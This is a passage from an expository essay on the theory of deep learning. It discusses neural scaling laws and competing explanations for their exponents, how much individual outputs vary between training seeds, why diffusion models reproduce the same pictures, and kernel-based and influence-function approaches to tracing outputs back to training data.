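Chan's most important objection for interpretability is that learning mechanics isn't meant to identify the algorithm that a particular network has learned, so nobody could use it to audit a model. Simon and colleagues don't dispute this, since they leave questions about meaning to mechanistic interpretability. The objection applies less to theories that start from one network's weights. But ARC has not fully explained a network with 432 weights, and in the Pythia-1B test the geometry of the loss indicated only roughly which components mattered.

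Other sceptics expect AI to work out its own theory before people do. Simon and colleagues think breakthroughs are more likely to come from scientists working with AI, as when ARC and an OpenAI model refuted the conjecture about cumulative error. They add that anyone who doesn't trust AI systems to police themselves will want a theory that people can understand. Chan thinks this is their weakest reply, largely because he doubts that current theory is useful.

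### Would a theory of data do better?

A commenter on Chan's review instead argues that deep learning theory is already impressive, so its failure to connect with the leading language models suggests that the important complexity lies in the data. Similarly, in neuroscience, understanding single neurons helps scientists judge how much of a brain's complexity lies inside its cells and how much in their organisation. The commenter admits that a theory of data is still at an early stage. For example, writing Ruby code is obviously more like writing Python code than like designing a jet turbine, but nobody knows how to derive this from the loss functions of the three tasks.

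Chan answers that theory was sophisticated in 2016 too, and failed then as well. The experiment with random labels had already shown that any theory of generalisation must take into account what the network has to learn, so he sees no reason to credit later theory with that discovery. He also doubts that theorists needed such heavy mathematics to reach their insights. He asks why a theory of data should be useful if a theory of learning has not been, and why an adequate explanation must exist at all. The learner matters as well as the data, since some systems would learn nothing from any amount of text.

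Simon and colleagues want both a theory of the structure in data and a theory of how networks learn it. The experiment with nested parentheses supports them. Both the seed and the data affected which rule a network learned, so neither theory alone would have been enough to explain the result.

### No formula for a cat

Another reason for pessimism is that meaningful functions are hard to describe mathematically. Simon and colleagues suggest trying to write down a function that tells dogs from cats using pixel values, and remark that people invented deep learning because this is difficult. If the rule inside a trained classifier had a short formula, a programmer might have written it without training a network.

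They respond by applying the mathematics to learning, whose laws can be short even when the learned function has no short description. The kernel formula for lazy networks fits on one line, but using it requires every training photograph and label. It therefore gives the output for a new photograph without describing what makes an animal a cat.

### How the average loss falls

Scaling laws are the most successful quantitative laws about large language models, so they are a good place to test both sides. A common form is

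L(N) = E + A/N^α

where L is the average test loss, N is the number of weights, and E, A and α are constants. The floor E is there because text is partly unpredictable, so even a perfect model would have some loss. A similar law relates the loss to the amount of training data.

Suppose the floor is 2, the exponent α is 1/3, and a model with 100 million weights has a loss of 3. Its excess loss, the part above the floor, is then 1. Each eightfold increase in N halves the excess:

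| Weights | Excess loss | Average loss | Typical probability given to the correct token |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 million | 1 | 3 | 5% |
| 800 million | 0.5 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 6.4 billion | 0.25 | 2.25 | 11% |
| 100 billion | 0.1 | 2.1 | 12% |

The last column is e^(−L), the geometric mean of the probabilities.

Leaving out the floor greatly lowers the exponent, to 0.05 for a pure power law through the first and last rows. Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, warn that it can easily make an exponent look less than half its true size. This omission may be one reason published exponents for model size range from below 0.1 to about 0.35.

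### Where the exponent might come from

One explanation is geometric. A photograph has thousands of pixels, but realistic photographs vary in far fewer independent ways, so they lie near a surface, or manifold, of lower dimension d. Utkarsh Sharma and Jared Kaplan derived a scaling law from this idea. In a simplified version, a model with N weights divides the surface into N patches and gives one answer for each. The width of a patch is proportional to N^(−1/d). If the correct answer varies smoothly, the error is proportional to this width, so the squared error is proportional to N^(−2/d). A hundred times as many weights then reduce the squared error by a factor of 100 if d = 2, but by a factor of only 1.6 if d = 20.

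Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, suppose instead that a model learns separate facts and skills, which they call quanta. A model either has a skill or lacks it, and it learns the most frequently used skills first. Let the share of tokens that need skill k be proportional to 1/k^(α+1). Once the model has learned n skills, its excess loss comes from the rest:

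excess loss ∝ 1/(n+1)^(α+1) + 1/(n+2)^(α+1) + … ≈ 1/(αn^α)

If every skill takes up the same number of weights, n is proportional to N, and the exponent for model size is α. When data is the limit, n is proportional to D^(1/(α+1)), where D is the number of training examples, because a skill must appear in the training data some minimum number of times to be learned. The exponent for data is therefore α/(α+1). With α = 1, doubling the weights halves the excess loss, but halving it with data takes four times as many examples, because skill 2n is only a quarter as common as skill n.

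To look for such skills, Michaud and colleagues took 10,000 tokens that the smallest Pythia model predicted well and grouped those with similar loss gradients. Many of the groups made sense, such as one containing tokens that continue a numerical sequence. If the theory is right, the size of a group should fall as a power of its rank, and the scaling law they had measured for Pythia implied an exponent of −1.08. They found about −1.24, with an uncertainty they put at 0.2 or more, so the result is compatible with the theory but is only a weak test of it. Ari Brill's *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) combines discrete skills and the data manifold in one theory.

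In both explanations the exponent depends on the data, but *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling* (Liu, Liu and Gore, 2025) proposes an explanation in which it mostly doesn't. The paper's toy model has to store many features in m dimensions and then recover them. Two random directions in m dimensions have an average squared overlap of 1/m, and when features far outnumber dimensions, no arrangement can keep every squared overlap much below that. Recovering one feature therefore picks up interference from the others, and the loss is proportional to 1/m. This held for several distributions of feature frequencies, as long as a few features weren't far more common than the rest. When Liu and colleagues suppressed superposition with weight decay, the model didn't store rare features, and the exponent again depended on the feature frequencies.

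In four families of open language models with up to 70 billion weights, the size-dependent part of the loss fell as a power of width, with a fitted exponent of 0.91 ± 0.04, close to the predicted 1. However, the toy model behind this prediction has no transformer layers, and Liu and colleagues didn't solve it exactly.

### Predicting exponents from text

Several explanations easily fit a power law, so Simon and colleagues regard predicting its exponent in advance as the decisive test. They write that no framework can yet do this robustly across realistic settings, but that recent work has made progress.

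*Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) uses two measurements of a text. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β). The uncertainty about the next token, given the n tokens before it, falls towards its floor as n^(−γ).

With P training tokens, random noise in measured correlations has a size of about P^(−1/2). A model can learn to use a token n places back only if the correlation exceeds this noise, so the longest usable context n* satisfies

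(n*)^(−β) ≈ P^(−1/2), which gives n* ≈ P^(1/(2β)).

If the model quickly learns to make good use of everything within that range, its excess loss is the uncertainty that remains at n*:

(n*)^(−γ) ≈ P^(−γ/(2β))

For TinyStories, a collection of simple stories written by AI, Cagnetta and colleagues measured γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88. These values predict an exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, they measured 0.265 and 0.94, which predict 0.141. They then trained transformers on different amounts of each text, and the measured loss curves agreed with the predictions over most of the range they tested.

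This answers Chan's complaint better than most responses do, because the prediction has no parameters fitted to the scaling curve. But it is only partly made in advance, because nobody can count enough long passages to measure γ directly, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained models. They got consistent values from different architectures and from a method that counts text without a neural network. Their largest training sets let models use only a few tens of tokens of context, whereas leading models are trained on trillions of tokens and accept contexts of 100,000 tokens or more.

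Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that large models behave quite differently. Language models convert scores into probabilities with a function called softmax, and the gradients shrink as the predictions become more confident. Liu and Gore conclude that the excess loss falls as τ^(−1/3) whatever the training text, where τ is training time weighted by the learning rate. The rate of improvement is therefore proportional to the fourth power of the excess loss, so halving the excess makes further improvement 16 times slower. In ordinary training, the amount of data used is roughly proportional to τ, so the excess loss also falls as the data grows, with an exponent of about 1/3.

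In this account, the excess loss includes terms proportional to 1/width and 1/depth. The number of weights is about 12 × width² × depth, so if width and depth grow together, the number of weights grows as the cube of the width. The exponent for model size is therefore 1/3, the same as for data. Compute is proportional to the number of weights times the amount of data. Splitting extra compute evenly between them gives an exponent of 1/6, so halving the excess loss takes 64 times the compute.

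When the exponent for training time was left free, fits to four Pythia models gave values from 0.31 to 0.37. The evidence for the width and depth terms is weaker in Pythia, which covers a limited range of sizes, but better in other model families. Liu and Gore suggest that Cagnetta and colleagues' exponents describe early training, before predictions become confident, and that the steeper law applies later.

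Barkeshli and colleagues tested whether the data must contain power laws for the loss to follow one. They trained small transformers to predict random walks on a network of 8,192 points, in which neither the connections nor the walks follow a power law, and the loss still followed one. They also trained transformers on real text and on increasingly simplified imitations of it. As the text became simpler, the exponent for model size changed steadily, while the exponent for dataset size stayed near 0.5.

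| Setting | Exponent for data | Fall in excess loss with ten times the data |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia text, predicted by Cagnetta and colleagues | 0.141 | 28% |
| TinyStories, predicted by Cagnetta and colleagues | 0.185 | 35% |
| Large language models, predicted by Liu and Gore | 1/3 | 54% |
| Real and simplified text, measured by Barkeshli and colleagues | About 0.5 | 68% |
| Random walks, measured by Barkeshli and colleagues | About 0.75 | 82% |

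Some of this spread may come from the fitting, since Cagnetta and colleagues' rescaled curves treat the floor as zero. The random walks don't refute Liu and Gore's argument either, because that argument requires confident predictions, and a walk moves from each point to one of about 13 neighbours with equal probability. But the table shows that agreement with one set of models is weak evidence for a general theory.

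Enoch and Dohmatob (2026), in *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, study a simpler case that allows a full calculation, a model that predicts each token from the previous one alone. They derive its loss from its width, the vocabulary size and how quickly word frequencies fall from common words to rare ones. The predicted curves closely match experiments on real text.

### Smooth averages and sudden abilities

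Even a perfect law for the average loss could miss what happens to individual abilities. Suppose there are five tasks, and the loss on task k is

1/(1 + e^(4(s − k)))

where s is the number of tenfold increases in the model's size. This S-shaped curve, a sigmoid, stays near 1 until s approaches k and then drops to nearly 0. The table shows three of the tasks and the average of all five.

| Size relative to the smallest model | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Average of five tasks |
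| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.70 |
| 316 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.60 |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.98 | 0.50 |
| 3,162 | 0.00 | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0.40 |
| 10,000 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.30 |

The average falls by the same amount in each row, to two decimal places. The loss on task 3 drops from 0.88 to 0.12 within a single tenfold increase, but the last column does not show when this happens. With many more tasks, each half as common as the one before, the average would follow a power law with an exponent of about 0.3.

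Michaud and colleagues trained networks on 500 small logical tasks, some much more common than others. As they added data or neurons, the average loss fell smoothly, but the networks learned each task abruptly at a certain scale.

The results for language models are less clear-cut. Michaud and colleagues recorded the losses of Pythia models of different sizes on about 10 million tokens. On some tokens the loss dropped suddenly at one model size, but on most it improved at several sizes. They suggest that most tokens depend on several skills, but acknowledge that learning may simply be gradual. They had only one training run for each size, so some of the sudden drops could be noise. The average loss was also not typical of individual tokens. Losses near zero were by far the most common, but most of the average came from tokens with losses of 5 to 10 bits, which means the model gave them probabilities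 between 1 in 32 and 1 in 1,024.

*Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning* (2026) follows tokens during training instead of across model sizes. Each of its examples shows a fairly sudden drop that a sigmoid fits well, and the drops come at very different times. The examples were chosen for their strong signal, so they can't show how common such drops are, but the paper also releases a million token curves that other researchers can use to check.

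Performance on whole tasks is harder to predict than the average loss. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) reports that, more often than not, performance on a task follows no predictable scaling law, even with the same training and validation data. Some tasks show no trend, some improve suddenly, and on others larger models do worse over part of the range. The review *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) cites a finding that as few as 39% of tasks scale reliably.

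Part of the irregularity comes from how researchers score answers. Suppose a ten-token answer counts as correct only if every token is right. If the tokens are independent and the chance of getting each one right rises from 80% to 90% to 95%, the score jumps from 11% to 35% to 60%. According to *Small-Scale Experiments*, better measures reduce the irregularity but don't remove it. The review also describes more encouraging work from 2025, in which a model's average loss corresponded to its abilities, even across architectures, as long as the training data stayed the same. This gives some support to those who want a theory of data.

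Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, argue that averaging token losses throws away useful information. They trained a neural network to forecast a model's accuracy on tasks. The network's mean error across 66 tasks was 1.99%, compared with 3.56% for a standard formula. Performance on individual tasks is therefore more predictable than simple scaling laws suggest, but the network's forecasts come without an explanation.

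### Facts, and what counts as useful

Experiments could settle several of these disagreements. Researchers could train the same large model for a long time on texts with different values of γ and β to find out whether the exponent depends on the text. Liu and Gore would expect about 1/3 each time, while Cagnetta and colleagues' formula gives a different value for each text. Training several seeds at every model size would show which sudden drops in token loss are real. Chan's claim about engineers can be tested too, and a survey would be better evidence than conversations.

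How much a theory should explain to count as useful depends on its purpose, so no experiment will settle the question. A company deciding how to divide its budget between a larger model and more data needs only a reliable law for the average loss. That law, however accurate, gives almost no help to an auditor who suspects a hidden flaw in one model.

Interpretability researchers are similarly divided. Simon and colleagues describe an ambitious camp, which wants a full scientific explanation of networks, and a pragmatic camp, which mostly wants targeted interventions for particular problems. A pragmatic researcher might be content with Hu and colleagues' forecasts if they helped decide which models to test more carefully. An ambitious researcher would still have to explain both the language model and the network that forecasts its performance.

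## Do averages settle the output on one input?

A law for the average loss helps an auditor only if the average limits what one network can do with one input. To see how far it does, split the output of a network trained with seed s into two parts:

f_s(x) = m(x) + d_s(x)

Here m(x) is the average over networks trained with different seeds, and d_s(x) is this network's deviation from it. If y is the correct output, the expected squared error on x is

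(m(x) − y)² + variance of d_s(x)

The average loss combines squared bias and variance. Suppose the correct output is 1. If every network outputs 0.9, the squared error is 0.01 and retraining doesn't change the output. If half the networks output 0.9 and the other half 1.1, the squared error is still 0.01, but the output depends on the seed.

### When the deviation shrinks with width

In the coin-flip network, the output on −1 keeps its random starting value. The standard deviation of this output is 0.71 at every width with the lazy scaling, but it shrinks as the network gets wider with the rich scaling. The variance in the rich case is 1/(2n) at width n, so the standard deviation is 0.07 at width 100 and 0.007 at width 10,000.

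A classifier's answer changes only if the deviation is larger than the top answer's lead over the next one. If the lead averages 0.1 across seeds, with the spread just calculated, about 8% of seeds reverse the answer at width 100 and practically none do at width 10,000. But if the lead averages 0.005, 24% of seeds still reverse it at width 10,000. Increasing the width narrows the band of unstable inputs around the boundary between two answers but doesn't remove it.

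Real networks show the same contrast. Vyas and colleagues found that the outputs of wide networks agreed on individual test inputs under µP but not under the lazy scaling.

The average m(x) also depends on width, so averaging many narrow networks doesn't reproduce a wide one. To find out why, Vyas and colleagues examined the kernels of trained image networks. The eigenvalues were almost the same at every width, but in narrow networks more of the target lay along directions that the network learns slowly. Late in training on the harder tasks, the loss approached its wide-network limit as a power of width, with an exponent clearly different from the 1 predicted by the usual finite-width corrections. Outputs varied far more between seeds when the networks trained repeatedly on images with many wrong labels.

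### Steady accuracy, unsteady answers

Suppose a test set has 10,000 inputs. Networks trained from different seeds all get 8,000 of them right, and an independent fair coin toss decides whether each network is right on each of the other 2,000. The average accuracy is 90%. The number of correct tosses has a standard deviation of √(2,000 · ¼) ≈ 22, so accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.22 percentage points across seeds. Yet two networks disagree on about half of the 2,000 inputs, or about 10% of the test set. If one shared toss decided all 2,000 instead, a network's accuracy would be either 80% or 100%. Accuracy is steady in the first case because errors on different inputs are independent, even though many individual answers change from seed to seed.

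Real image classifiers behave much like this. Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, trained a small image network on CIFAR-10 60,000 times for each of four training lengths, changing only the seed. After 64 passes through the data, the average accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 points across runs. The networks classified one test image correctly in 36.2% of the runs and another in 60.7%. If the two results were independent, both images would be classified correctly in 21.97% of runs, and they were in 21.83%. A simulation that treated every image as an independent biased coin gave a standard deviation of 0.145 points, close to the observed 0.15.

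These figures also imply that a typical network gets about 558 of the 10,000 test images wrong, and that a second network gets about 210 of those right.

Lucky seeds are therefore not better networks. When Jordan split the test images into two halves, the top quarter of runs on one half did only 0.02 points better than average on the other. He estimated that accuracy on an unlimited supply of new images would vary between seeds by only 0.033 points. For a task with two classes, he also proved an approximate formula for the variance of the test accuracy,

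variance ≈ e/(2n)

where e is the average error rate and n is the number of test inputs. The formula holds if accuracy on unlimited data hardly varies and the networks are collectively calibrated, a condition explained below. With e = 0.1 and n = 10,000 it gives the 0.22 points of the example. Across 511 two-class tasks made from CIFAR-10, its predictions fitted the measured spread with an R² of 0.996. So an aggregate statistic can predict how much instability there is in total, but not which inputs it affects.

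### Estimating the error from disagreement

In the example, the disagreement rate and the error rate are both 10%. *Assessing Generalization via Disagreement* (Jiang, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2021) found that the two are close for real networks as well. One can therefore estimate the test error by training the same network twice on the same data and counting how often the two copies disagree on new, unlabeled inputs.

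This happens because networks trained with different seeds are collectively well calibrated. Suppose the task is to tell cats from dogs, and let q be the share of networks that label an input "cat". Calibration means that, among all inputs with the same q, a fraction q are cats. Two networks disagree on such an input with probability 2q(1 − q). The probability that the input is a dog and a network labels it "cat" is q(1 − q), and the probability of the opposite error is the same, so a network is wrong with probability 2q(1 − q) as well.

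The equality fails when all the networks make the same mistakes. If every network in the example were wrong on 500 of the 8,000 stable inputs, the error would rise to 15% while the disagreement stayed at 10%. Kirsch and Gal (2022), in *A Note on "Assessing Generalization of SGD via Disagreement"*, point out that calibration can get worse as disagreement rises, which is when an estimate of the error would be most useful. Checking calibration on a new data set also requires labels, so without them the method can fail unnoticed. Agreement between seeds on one input is evidence that the output is stable, but not that it is correct.

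### Which answers stay unstable

Averages most clearly fail to settle the output in near-ties, where the average network hardly prefers one answer to another. They can also fail on inputs unlike the training data. Jordan trained 1,000 networks on ImageNet photographs and estimated that their true accuracy varied by 0.034 points on ordinary photographs, but by 0.257 points on sketches of the same kinds of objects. Errors on the sketches tend to occur together, so some seeds really are better at sketches than others. When he adapted BERT-Large, an older language model, to a small task, true accuracy varied by 2.08 points between seeds, ten times as much as for the smaller BERT-Base.

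Longer training makes the errors on different images more independent, which steadies the average, but it doesn't reliably stop individual answers from changing between runs. Cecilia Summers and Michael Dinneen varied the length of training on CIFAR-10 from 50 to 2,000 passes and found similar variation between runs (*Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, 2021). They also showed that changing a single bit in the starting weights can produce as much disagreement as changing the whole seed. Jordan reproduced this result but found that it depends on the length of training. Such sensitivity makes it unlikely that any short formula could predict the deviation for a given seed. A theory could still predict the distribution of deviations, and therefore the chance that retraining would change the answer.

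Language models trained with different seeds also get similar average scores while differing in their answers to individual questions. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) trained 45 new versions of the Pythia models, bringing the total to ten seeds for each of five sizes from 14 million to 410 million weights. The starting weights and the order of the training text varied with the seed. Accuracy on multiple-choice tests was similar across seeds, apart from two runs of the largest model whose training loss had spiked. Tests of what the models' internal activity encoded about grammar and meaning also gave consistent results.

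The individual answers agreed much less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's κ, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. On two science tests, κ peaked at about 0.7 after roughly 1,000 training steps, then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there until training ended at step 143,000. If four answers are equally popular, a κ of 0.5 means two models pick the same answer 62.5% of the time. The early peak may reflect a stage when models rely mostly on word frequency, which hardly depends on the seed.

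These models are tiny by 2026 standards. Better models probably agree more often on easy questions, if only because they get more of them right. The experiment doesn't show how often better models would agree on hard questions.

### The same noise gives the same picture

Image-generating diffusion models provide the best evidence that theory can predict single outputs. Engineers train such a model by adding noise to photographs and having a network estimate the clean originals. To generate a picture, the model starts from pure noise and removes it in many small steps. If the steps add no further randomness, the starting noise determines the picture, so we can treat the noise as the input and the picture as the output.

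Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Reproducibility and Generalizability in Diffusion Models*, gave the same 10,000 noise inputs to seven models trained on CIFAR-10. The models differed in training method and architecture, and included both convolutional networks and transformers. They counted two pictures as matching if a copy-detection program gave them a similarity above 0.6. Even the least similar pair of models matched on about 70% of the inputs. Two older kinds of image generator, GANs and VAEs, showed no such agreement.

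With very few training images, diffusion models agree because they all reproduce those images. With more data, the agreement at first declines, then returns when the models begin to produce new pictures. When the models had to fill in missing parts of a picture instead of generating a whole one, convolutional models still agreed with one another, and transformers with other transformers, but agreement between the two types dropped markedly.

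### A formula for each generated picture

If a diffusion model learned its task perfectly, it could never produce a new picture. Let x₁, …, x_N be the training images and z a noisy image with noise of variance σ². Leaving aside a rescaling that some models use, the best estimate of the clean image is

D(z) = w₁x₁ + … + w_N x_N, with wᵢ proportional to exp(−|z − xᵢ|²/(2σ²))

This is an average of the training images, with more weight on those closer to z. If there are two, at squared distances of 1 and 2 from z, the closer one gets 62% of the weight when σ² = 1 and more than 99.99% when σ² = 0.05. As the noise goes to zero, the estimate approaches the nearest training image.

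Kamb and Ganguli (2024), in *An analytic theory of creativity in convolutional diffusion models*, asked what the best estimate would be under two restrictions typical of convolutional networks. Locality means that the estimate for a pixel depends only on a small patch around it. Translation symmetry means that the network applies the same rule everywhere in the image. For pixel p, the best estimate is then

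D(z)ₚ = sum over all training patches q of w_q · (centre pixel of q), with w_q proportional to exp(−|zₚ − q|²/(2σ²))

where zₚ is the patch of z around p. It is the same formula, with patches in place of whole images. Different parts of the picture can now settle on patches from different training images, or from different places in them, and the result is a mosaic. Kamb and Ganguli proved that if the process converges, every pixel ends up equal to the centre of the training patch that best matches its surroundings.

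The simplest example has only two training images, one all black and one all white, and uses patches of 3 × 3 pixels. In a finished picture, every pixel must be black or white and match the majority of the patch centred on it. Stripes two pixels wide satisfy this rule, because six of the nine pixels in each patch have the same colour as the centre. Stripes one pixel wide don't, because only three do. Even with two training images, the number of allowed pictures grows exponentially with the size of the image.

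To test the theory, Kamb and Ganguli trained two common types of convolutional network, a ResNet and a UNet, and compared each generated picture with the one the formula produces from the same noise. The table gives the median r², where 1 is a perfect match.

| Training images | ResNet | UNet |
| --- | --- | --- |
| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| FashionMNIST (clothing) | 0.90 | 0.93 |
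| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| CelebA (faces) | 0.96 | 0.90 |

The theory predicts individual whole pictures for networks in the rich regime. The kernel formula for lazy networks also predicts single outputs, but it fits real networks much less well. The theory also reproduces some of the networks' mistakes, such as trousers with three legs. Towards the end of the process the patches are less than about five pixels wide, so distant parts of the picture develop independently and the number of legs isn't constrained to two.

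But the prediction isn't made entirely in advance, because Kamb and Ganguli measured the patch size at each noise level in the trained networks and put it into the formula. To predict the UNet's faces, they also had to drop translation symmetry and let each pixel use only patches from the same position. A UNet can use the whole image to determine a pixel's position, which helps with faces because the eyes are always in roughly the same place. The ResNet uses at most 17 × 17 pixels of the 32 × 32 image at once, and the formula with translation symmetry fitted it better.

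The theory is less accurate for networks with attention layers, which connect distant parts of an image. For a UNet with attention trained on CIFAR-10, the median r² fell to 0.77, though the formula for perfect training reached only 0.48. The network often produced a recognisable object where the theory predicted only a mosaic of similar colours. All these images are small, and none of the models took text prompts, so the results don't directly cover commercial image generators.

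### Does locality come from the network or the data?

Transformers have no built-in locality, yet they often produce the same pictures as convolutional networks. Lukoianov, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *Locality in Image Diffusion Models Emerges from Data Statistics*, argue that locality comes mainly from correlations between pixels. Their evidence starts from the Wiener filter, the best possible linear denoiser. It splits the image into its principal components, which are uncorrelated patterns of variation in the training images, and multiplies the strength of each one by

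λ/(λ + σ²)

where λ is the variance of the component in the training data. Strong patterns pass through almost unchanged, and weak ones shrink towards the average.

An example with two pixels shows where locality comes from. If each pixel has a variance of 1 and their correlation is 0.8, the principal components are their sum and difference, with variances of 1.8 and 0.2. At a noise variance of σ² = 1, the filter estimates the left pixel as 0.40 times its noisy value plus 0.24 times that of the right pixel. If the pixels were uncorrelated, the right one would have no influence. In ordinary photographs, nearby pixels are the most strongly correlated, so the best filter is local. The filter's range also shrinks as the noise decreases. At σ² = 0.01 the two weights are 0.97 and 0.02, which is consistent with the shrinking patches that Kamb and Ganguli measured.

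For centred photographs of faces, the theory instead predicts links between distant regions such as the two eyes, because they are correlated. Lukoianov and colleagues found these links in trained networks. They also edited the correlations in a training set, too slightly for a person to notice, and the network trained on it developed the corresponding long-range pattern. Since the architecture stayed the same, this is strong evidence that the pattern comes from correlations in the data.

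In their comparison, the plain Wiener filter matched a trained UNet better than the earlier formulas based on training images or patches. The best match came from combining the two, by replacing the fitted square patches in Kamb and Ganguli's formula with regions calculated from the data. This also removes the need to measure anything in the trained network. *Towards a Mechanistic Explanation of Diffusion Model Generalization* likewise combines local denoisers and reports a lower error than previous methods.

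The architecture still has some influence. The ResNet and the UNet were trained on the same faces, but the UNet's pictures had more structure and matched a different formula. In the revised version of their paper, Lukoianov and colleagues accept that architecture affects picture quality but hold that its main role is to capture the locality already present in the data.

### Predicting which pictures will differ

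If the data determine the picture, two models trained on different photographs of the same kind should also agree. In *A Random Matrix Theory Perspective on the Consistency of Diffusion Models*, Wang, Zavatone-Veth and Pehlevan (2026) trained models on two non-overlapping halves of a collection of face photographs. Given the same noise, the models again produced similar pictures, closer to each other than to the nearest training photographs.

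A linear model explains much of this agreement. Applying the Wiener filter at every step from strong noise down to none gives a picture whose strength along each principal component, measured from the average image, is

√λ · (strength of the noise along that component)

with the noise scaled to have variance 1. If λ is 4 and the noise is 1.5, the picture's strength is 3. The formula requires only the average and the correlations of the training images, and these hardly differ between two large random halves. When Wang and colleagues deliberately chose halves with different averages or variances, the models' pictures matched much less well.

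The formula also predicts which noise inputs give less stable outputs. Suppose the second half of the data gives λ = 4.4 instead of 4. For a noise strength of 1.5, the results are 3 and 3.15, but for 0.1 they are 0.20 and 0.21. Noise that lies far along the high-variance directions therefore leads to larger differences. Wang and colleagues calculated the expected difference for each of 1,000 noise inputs using only the correlations and the number of training images. For UNets trained on 30,000 faces each, the rank correlation with the actual differences was 0.33. The calculation therefore predicts stability for single inputs, but only weakly, and the actual differences were much larger than the linear theory predicts.

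Wang and colleagues suggest that diffusion models agree when other generators don't because the data distribution uniquely determines the ideal denoiser. In a GAN or a VAE, rotating the space of random inputs doesn't change the overall distribution of pictures, so two equally good models may produce different pictures from the same input. Language models usually choose each word at random from a set of probabilities, so a text depends on a long chain of random choices.

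Agreement also depends on how researchers measure it. Two pictures with slightly different shading count as a match, but comparisons of classifiers or multiple-choice answers usually count only the top choice. If one language model gives two answers probabilities of 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, their top answers differ even though the models almost agree. A κ of 0.5 between seeds may therefore make the models look more different than they are. Researchers could check this by comparing the probabilities that the public PolyPythias models assign to each answer.

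## Tracing one output to training examples

In the formula for image generators with local patches, every finished pixel comes from an identifiable patch of a training image. Classifiers and language models blend their training data much more thoroughly, so their outputs are harder to trace. In the kernel formula for lazy networks, each output is a sum with one term per training example, which seems to solve this problem. In the earlier calculation, example A had target 1, example B had target −1, and the output on a new input was 1.0, the sum of 1.6 from A and −0.6 from B.

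Retraining on A alone gives an output of 0.8, not the 1.6 left after subtracting B's contribution. A's coefficient falls from 2 to 1 because it no longer has to offset B's effect. Including B in the training data therefore raises the output from 0.8 to 1.0, even though B's contribution is negative. The effects of removing each example also don't sum to the effect of removing both. Removing A lowers the output by 1.3 and removing B lowers it by 0.2, but removing both lowers it by only 1.0.

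An example's contribution describes part of the training that took place, while the effect of removing the example concerns a training run that didn't. Someone who wants to know whether a bad example caused an error, or whether deleting a private document would change an answer, needs the effect of removal. Most research in this field, called data attribution, tries to predict that effect.

### Is every trained network a kernel machine?

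The kernel formula requires a kernel that stays fixed during training. Domingos (2020), in *Every Model Learned by Gradient Descent Is Approximately a Kernel Machine*, dropped this condition. When the steps are very small, the earlier equation for how an output changes holds for any network, with the tangent kernel at the current weights, Kₜ, in place of the fixed one. For a general loss, the error on example i becomes ℓ′ᵢ, the derivative of that example's loss with respect to the output on it. Adding up the changes over the whole of training gives

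f(x) = f₀(x) − Σᵢ ∫ Kₜ(x, xᵢ) ℓ′ᵢ(t) dt

Domingos then defined a path kernel K(x, xᵢ), which is the sum of Kₜ over training, and rewrote the formula as

f(x) = f₀(x) + Σᵢ aᵢ K(x, xᵢ)

with aᵢ as the average of −ℓ′ᵢ, weighted by Kₜ. This looks like a kernel machine, a method that stores its training examples and compares each new input with them. He concluded that deep networks work in much the same way, and questioned the common view that they discover new representations of the data.

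The main objection is that a true kernel machine uses the same coefficients aᵢ for every input, whereas here they depend on x. Suppose −ℓ′ᵢ is 1 in the first half of training and 0.2 in the second. Input P resembles example i only in the first half, and input Q resembles it just as strongly but only in the second. Both inputs have the same path kernel with the example, but its coefficient is 1 for P and 0.2 for Q. If the coefficients may vary with the input, one can write almost any function in this form, so we learn little about neural networks from the form alone. Domingos concedes the dependence in a remark. His integral still correctly measures how much each example changed the output during training, but it doesn't support his conclusion about representations, because training changes the features that Kₜ depends on.

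Real training also takes steps of finite size. *An Exact Kernel Equivalence for Finite Classification Models* (Bell, Geyer and colleagues, 2023) makes the account exact for such steps by averaging the new input's gradient along each one. The two-neuron network from the beginning shows why this works. In its first step, u₁ and a₁ both rose from 1 to 1.2, and the output on the input 2 rose by 0.88. The output's rate of change with each of these weights is 2 at the start of the step, which would give a rise of only 0.8. The average rate along the step is 2.2, which gives exactly 0.88.

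The result is a separate kernel machine for every training step. For classifiers trained with cross-entropy, Bell and colleagues merged these into one machine with fixed coefficients, provided that the untrained network gives the same output for every input. The coefficients are fixed because, if the outputs are log-probabilities, the derivative of the loss with respect to them depends only on the label, which doesn't change during training.

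Guo, He and Morel (2026), in *On Interpolation Formulas Describing Neural Network Generalization*, derived similar formulas for the output averaged over the choice of random training batches, including for training with Adam. In *Second-Order Path Kernel Interpolation Formulas in Machine Learning* (2026), they added a correction proportional to the learning rate, which gives extra weight to directions in which the loss has high curvature. But none of these formulas gives the effect of removing an example, because removal would change the path of the weights and therefore every other example's contribution.

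### Influence functions

Statisticians have studied removal since the 1970s. They give each example's loss a weight βᵢ, which is 1 in ordinary training and 0 if the example is missing. The influence function measures how fast some quantity φ, such as the loss on a new input, changes with βᵢ. If training ends at a minimum w*, the weighted gradients there cancel:

Σⱼ βⱼ ∇ℓⱼ(w*) = 0

When βᵢ rises slightly, the minimum has to move so that the sum stays at zero. Differentiating with respect to βᵢ gives

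∇ℓᵢ + H · dw*/dβᵢ = 0, and therefore dw*/dβᵢ = −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ

where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the total loss. By the chain rule, the influence of example i on φ is

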